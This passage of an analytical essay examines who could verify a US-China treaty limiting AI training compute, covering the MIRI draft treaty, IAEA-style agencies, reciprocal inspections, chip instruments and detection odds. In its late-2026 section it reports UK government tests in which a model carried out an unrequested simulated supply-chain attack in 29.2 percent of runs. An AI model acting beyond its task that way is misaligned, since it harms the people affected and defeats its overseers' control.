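- The state used its declared chips in the way it described.
- That use complied with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- The state has no undeclared data centres large enough to matter.

A state that wants to cheat will lie about whatever inspectors check least well. Excellent instruments in declared data centres would therefore achieve little if nobody could find the hidden data centres. The IAEA faced the same problem with undeclared nuclear sites in Iraq.

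### How big a hidden data centre would have to be

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. They measure computing power in H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and calculate that 16 of them would take about two years to reach the limit:

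*time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second)*

At realistic efficiency, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them would take 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴), or about 63 million, seconds to perform 10²⁴ operations. The table extends the calculation to larger data centres and to a limit 100 times higher. The last column gives the MIRI researchers' view of how easily governments could find a data centre of each size.

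| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

These figures are rough, since very large groups of chips work less efficiently, but where the limit is set affects who has to inspect. A state could break the lower limit within months in a data centre small enough to hide in an office building. Breaking the higher one in a reasonable time would take a site that satellites and intelligence agencies could probably find, so inspectors could concentrate on a short list of places.

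That advantage would not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and the search for hidden chips would get harder each time. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

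### Secrets, skills and owners

An inspector could copy an AI model and carry it away, which isn't possible with a covered warhead. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. A thief would have the product itself, which is far more useful than a description of it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore describes the ideal system as one that shows a country that its rival is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Outsiders would need intrusive access to laboratories, which would be expensive to arrange safely.

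Inspectors would also need skills that few people have. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. The head of an Amazon laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. An inspectorate would have to recruit largely from the companies it inspected, or from their American and Chinese competitors. Baruch's solution was to let the inspectorate do its own research, but an AI inspectorate that did so would compete with the companies it inspected.

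Private companies own most of the data centres. One company may own the chips, a second may rent them, and the data may belong to thousands of customers. If inspectors find a violation, they have to work out which company was responsible and whether its government knew. The OPCW already inspects private chemical plants, so private ownership is a familiar obstacle. Scher and colleagues add that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. But those inspectors work for the US government, and companies might fear a foreign inspector much more.

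Other countries matter too, above all Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. China claims Taiwan, which can't join most international organizations. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants through an agreement with the United States, and the MIRI researchers suggest copying this arrangement. China might object to a similar arrangement that gave the United States a special role at TSMC's factories.

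### "Something like an IAEA"

The best-known proposal for an AI inspectorate came from a company, OpenAI. On 22 May 2023, according to Quartz, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a blog post about AI that surpasses human intelligence. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. This international authority would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. They did not explain who would appoint its inspectors or which governments would judge the results.

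Critics responded within weeks. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that nuclear technology and AI are very different. Stewart (2023) accepted that IAEA safeguards provide confidence about nuclear material, but thought them a poor model for advanced AI. *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Digital Watch's summary of his article, gives three of his reasons: AI is intangible, private companies dominate it, and nobody has established how it would destroy the world.

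The point about intangibility is strong for models and code but weaker for chips, which inspectors can count and seal. Disagreement about the danger is a more serious obstacle, because governments won't accept intrusive inspections to prevent something they don't expect to happen.

The IAEA is also an imperfect model for an AI agency because it has never had to apply its full safeguards to the recognised nuclear powers, whereas an AI agency would have to concentrate on the two strongest countries.

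Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, is more sympathetic to the model. After reviewing how the IAEA and the OPCW dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia, he concludes that such organizations are good at gathering evidence but depend on powerful governments for enforcement. He doesn't expect any agreement to last indefinitely, and sees its purpose as buying time for research on how to control advanced AI.

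Wasil also discusses a proposal by Ian Hogarth, who chairs Britain's AI Security Institute, to allow research on superintelligence only in one secure international laboratory. As under the Baruch Plan, this would simplify inspection because any such project elsewhere would be illegal. The laboratory could also give inspectors current experience of the field. But the United States and China would have to give up their own leading projects first, and the Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on the order of much simpler steps in 1946.

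### Instruments in place of people

Later researchers have mostly left the choice of inspector open. Baker and colleagues exclude it from their study and refer only to a "Verifier", which could be a government or a third party. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists an institution's powers, its decision-making and the balance between countries as subjects for future work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on verification and self-reporting, and assumes that leaders already strongly want an agreement.

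The most international of these projects is probably the Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), which examines five families of possible agreements. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a summary by IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the report. Harack (2026) later argued in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without states or companies revealing their secrets.

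Baker and colleagues describe the tools in most detail. Security features inside a chip could keep a signed record of its work. Devices on the cables between chips could record a random sample of the traffic, which analysts would compare with the declared work. Sensors could measure power use and heat to show whether the chips had done more than the state declared. The remaining methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

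To check a declared training run, the Verifier could repeat random parts of it and see whether the results matched. This requires putting the inspected state's model on a computer that the Verifier trusts, so Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides share control. The Verifier would supply and operate the computer. The inspected state would control the room around it, block radio signals, search people on their way out and let only a small amount of information leave, such as "pass" or "fail". Like the covers that Russian and American crews put over their warheads, these measures would protect secrets during an inspection.

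However, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. They note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection on an Intel security chip despite its high official rating. If the built-in security of AI chips proved inadequate, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Some external devices would avoid that expense because engineers could add them to existing chips. But somebody has to design, build and install them, so deciding who inspects partly means deciding who makes the equipment.

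### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues give a far fuller account of who would inspect. Their treaty would set up an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, and a technical body under a Director-General whom the Council appoints. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and suspicious locations would be subject to challenge inspections.

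| Question | Approval of a training run | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who names the inspectors? | The United States and China | The accusing and inspected states both have to approve the team |
| Who pays? | Not specified, though Council members fund the coalition's budget | Not specified |
| Who chooses the site? | The developer declares it | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Who gets the results? | The technical body, which shares them with both governments | The Executive Council |
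| Who judges compliance? | Either country's inspectors can refuse approval; the Council judges violations | The Executive Council |

Approving training runs would be an unusually strong form of national observation. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the site, examine the code and give written permission before the run could start. This would apply in every member country, so a French company would need permission from both the United States and China to train a medium-sized model in France. The two countries would also interview researchers and provide auditors to work inside high-risk organizations.

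Instruments would do much of the continuous monitoring. The draft lists cameras, power and heat sensors, features on the chips, and reruns of declared work. If the technical body could not tell what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, which makes the draft easier to accept but creates an obvious place to cheat.

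The Council is the weakest part of the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues compare it to the IAEA's Board, where no state has a veto, but their Council would act only by consensus. They also model their challenge inspections on the OPCW's, which the accused state can't block. Under the draft, however, either China or the United States could apparently block an inspection on its own territory by refusing consent, and could also prevent a finding that it had broken the treaty.

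The draft relies on national action to fill this gap. Each of the two powers would run its own verification, and the technical body would have to give both everything it received. A member with credible evidence of a serious violation could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The Council would review these actions for compliance with the treaty. In the most serious cases, each state would therefore judge for itself, as in Antarctica, but with much more dangerous consequences.

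The drafters cite the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for such action, but those attacks caused the IAEA to lose access to Iran's enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre could likewise end the inspections meant to find others.

Requiring a technical body to pass everything it learns to the US and Chinese governments also breaks Blix's rule that intelligence should flow only towards the inspectors. Other countries would have good reason to hesitate before letting such a body in.

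Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't currently want such a treaty, and propose building up to it in stages. They admit that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that sensitive information could leak, but they consider continuing the race much more dangerous.

### What exists in late 2026

Several kinds of outside checking have begun, but none is verification between states. The closest is testing by national institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American companies' models, often before release. The Next Web described the institute's September 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs with some safeguards switched off, the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested. According to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*,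 from tomsmilton's personal newsletter, the institute was also the only government body outside the United States to receive access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

In these cases, British officials were checking a product from another country, which may be useful practice for verification. But the United States had made no promise to Britain about those models, and access depended on the companies' consent. The institute, Anthropic and the non-profit group OpenMined have also piloted a method for testing models confidentially, using security features on chips. This pilot may be more relevant to a treaty than the ordinary tests, because a rival government would not get Britain's friendly access.

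Nine countries and the European Union set up an international network of AI institutes in November 2024. The network's members have run joint tests and compared methods, which could help governments agree on what counts as a fair test. The members don't inspect one another, and China was not among the founders.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Embedded evaluators could see much more than a visitor who tests a finished model. But a company that admits them voluntarily can normally end the arrangement, and the evaluators do not report to a foreign government.

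On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Each auditor would report on an American company within an American system, so a Chinese official would have no particular reason to believe the result.

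The talks between the United States and China involve the right governments. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Neither includes limits or inspectors. The incident channel could still help with verification later, since one government could use it to ask about a suspicious event before making an accusation. The two sides have not settled on a name for the talks, which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

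### One limit and four designs

Suppose the United States and China agree to ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each declares 50 data centres large enough to break the limit. These numbers are invented, but we can use the case to compare how well the four inspection designs would work. Under all four, the two governments would probably have to rely on their own intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

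A numerical limit would make compliance easier to judge, because both sides would know in advance what counted as a violation. The limit would be arbitrary, as the IAEA's significant quantity is.

### Each side's own observers

Under the Antarctic design, American observers could enter any declared Chinese data centre at any time, and Chinese observers could do the same in the United States. The best argument for this design is that each government would believe its own people. Only two governments need reassurance, so it matters less that a third country might consider the observers biased. The observers would have a strong incentive to search thoroughly, and no committee could block their visits or weaken their reports.

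The strongest objection to national observers is that they could steal what they were inspecting. An Antarctic research station contains few secrets, but an observer with free access to a data centre might be able to copy a leading model. The government that sent the observer would be strongly tempted to use the visit for spying, as the United States apparently used UNSCOM's relay stations in Iraq. The company's owners and the host government would know about this temptation.

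The host could escort the observers, search them and keep them away from the computers. Both governments would probably insist on these restrictions, but an observer who can see only the outside of a rack of chips learns almost nothing about a training run. The two governments would then have to negotiate exactly what observers could measure, and would end up with an agreement much closer to New START.

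### Reciprocal teams with quotas

The best argument for a system like New START's, in which each country inspects the other, is that it worked between rivals for years because each side could retaliate if the other restricted access. American and Chinese companies both have secrets to protect, so each government would have a reason to propose only inspection measures that it could accept for its own companies.

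The strongest objection is that a training run doesn't wait for the inspectors. A missile with too many warheads may stay in its silo for months, but a data centre with 100,000 H100s could break the limit in 12 days and then go back to ordinary work. Suppose each side has 20 visits a year, the same number as the MIRI draft's cap on challenge inspections in one country, and chooses the place and date at random. The chance that any one visit finds the run in progress is:

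*(1 ÷ 50) × (12 ÷ 365) = about 0.07 percent*

Twenty visits raise the chance only to about 1.3 percent. A data centre with 10,000 chips would need almost four months to break the limit, and 20 visits would have about a 12 percent chance of catching the run, assuming the inspectors recognised it.

If each data centre kept a log that its owner could not alter, inspectors could detect a prohibited run on any visit later that year. Inspectors who visited 20 different sites late in the year would then have a 40 percent chance of finding the violation. The two sides could also station inspectors permanently at the largest sites, as they did at the missile factory in Votkinsk. Either change would make the quota less important, but each would require more cooperation than a few short visits.

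Disputes over other issues could also interrupt reciprocal inspections. If the United States and China quarrelled over Taiwan, one of them could suspend inspections, as Russia did over Ukraine. A developer could then break the limit before the other government had decided how to respond.

### A standing agency

An international agency could keep its own inspectors at the largest data centres all year. The best argument for such an agency is that it could follow chips from the factory to the data centre, inspect in other countries that joined, and give all members the same report. A bilateral limit would be much less useful if an American or Chinese company could train a forbidden model in a third country, so the two governments might soon need an agency even if they didn't want one at first.

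The strongest objection to an international agency concerns who would control it. If its council could act only when the United States and China both agreed, either could block a finding against itself. If a majority could decide, countries with very little AI capacity could outvote the two that have most of it on questions about those two countries' own security. The United States has recently fallen far behind on its OPCW dues, so it seems unlikely to submit its largest companies to a majority vote in a new organization.

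*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, considers a compromise in which membership is worldwide but the leading AI countries get permanent seats or extra decision-making power. This could persuade the two powers to join, but giving them a veto would bring back the deadlock.

The agency would be more useful if it could report facts without a vote. Its inspectors might tell both governments that a data centre had performed 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in one run, and leave them to debate what to do. Findlay recommends this division between fact-finding and decisions. The agency would still need experts whom neither side suspected of working for the other.

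### Jointly built instruments

In a mixed system, American and Chinese engineers would design the sensors and recording devices together, and both governments would receive the readings at the same time. Small teams from the two countries would install the devices, check the seals and investigate anything odd. Baker and colleagues suggest that the designs be as simple as possible, open to public examination and identical on both sides. The test-ban treaty's stations, which sign their data digitally, and the equipment that ABACC shares with the IAEA are modest precedents.

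The best argument for this design is that a device can monitor a site continuously while revealing very little. If the instruments at all 50 declared sites worked properly, they would detect a forbidden run at any of them, whenever it took place. The two governments would need fewer people inside each other's data centres, which would reduce the opportunities for theft. Amodo argues in the newsletter *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that such technology would let the two countries slow down without naively trusting each other.

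The strongest objection is that each side would have to trust hardware the other had helped to build, which might hide something like the antennas reported in UNSCOM's relay stations. Baker and colleagues propose scanning the devices and taking apart a random sample.

Taking apart a random sample of devices should work fairly well against cheating on the scale that matters. To hide a large run at one of 50 similar sites, a state would have to tamper with all the devices there, or about 2 percent of the total. A sample of 50 devices would have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, chance of including at least one from that site. With 150 devices, the chance would be about 95 percent. The calculation assumes that the experts would recognise a hidden change in a complicated device, which is not certain.

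The instruments would also take time to develop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a competent state trying to cheat in secret. They think governments would have to keep inspectors in the data centres continuously or have the chips switched off until the technology matures.
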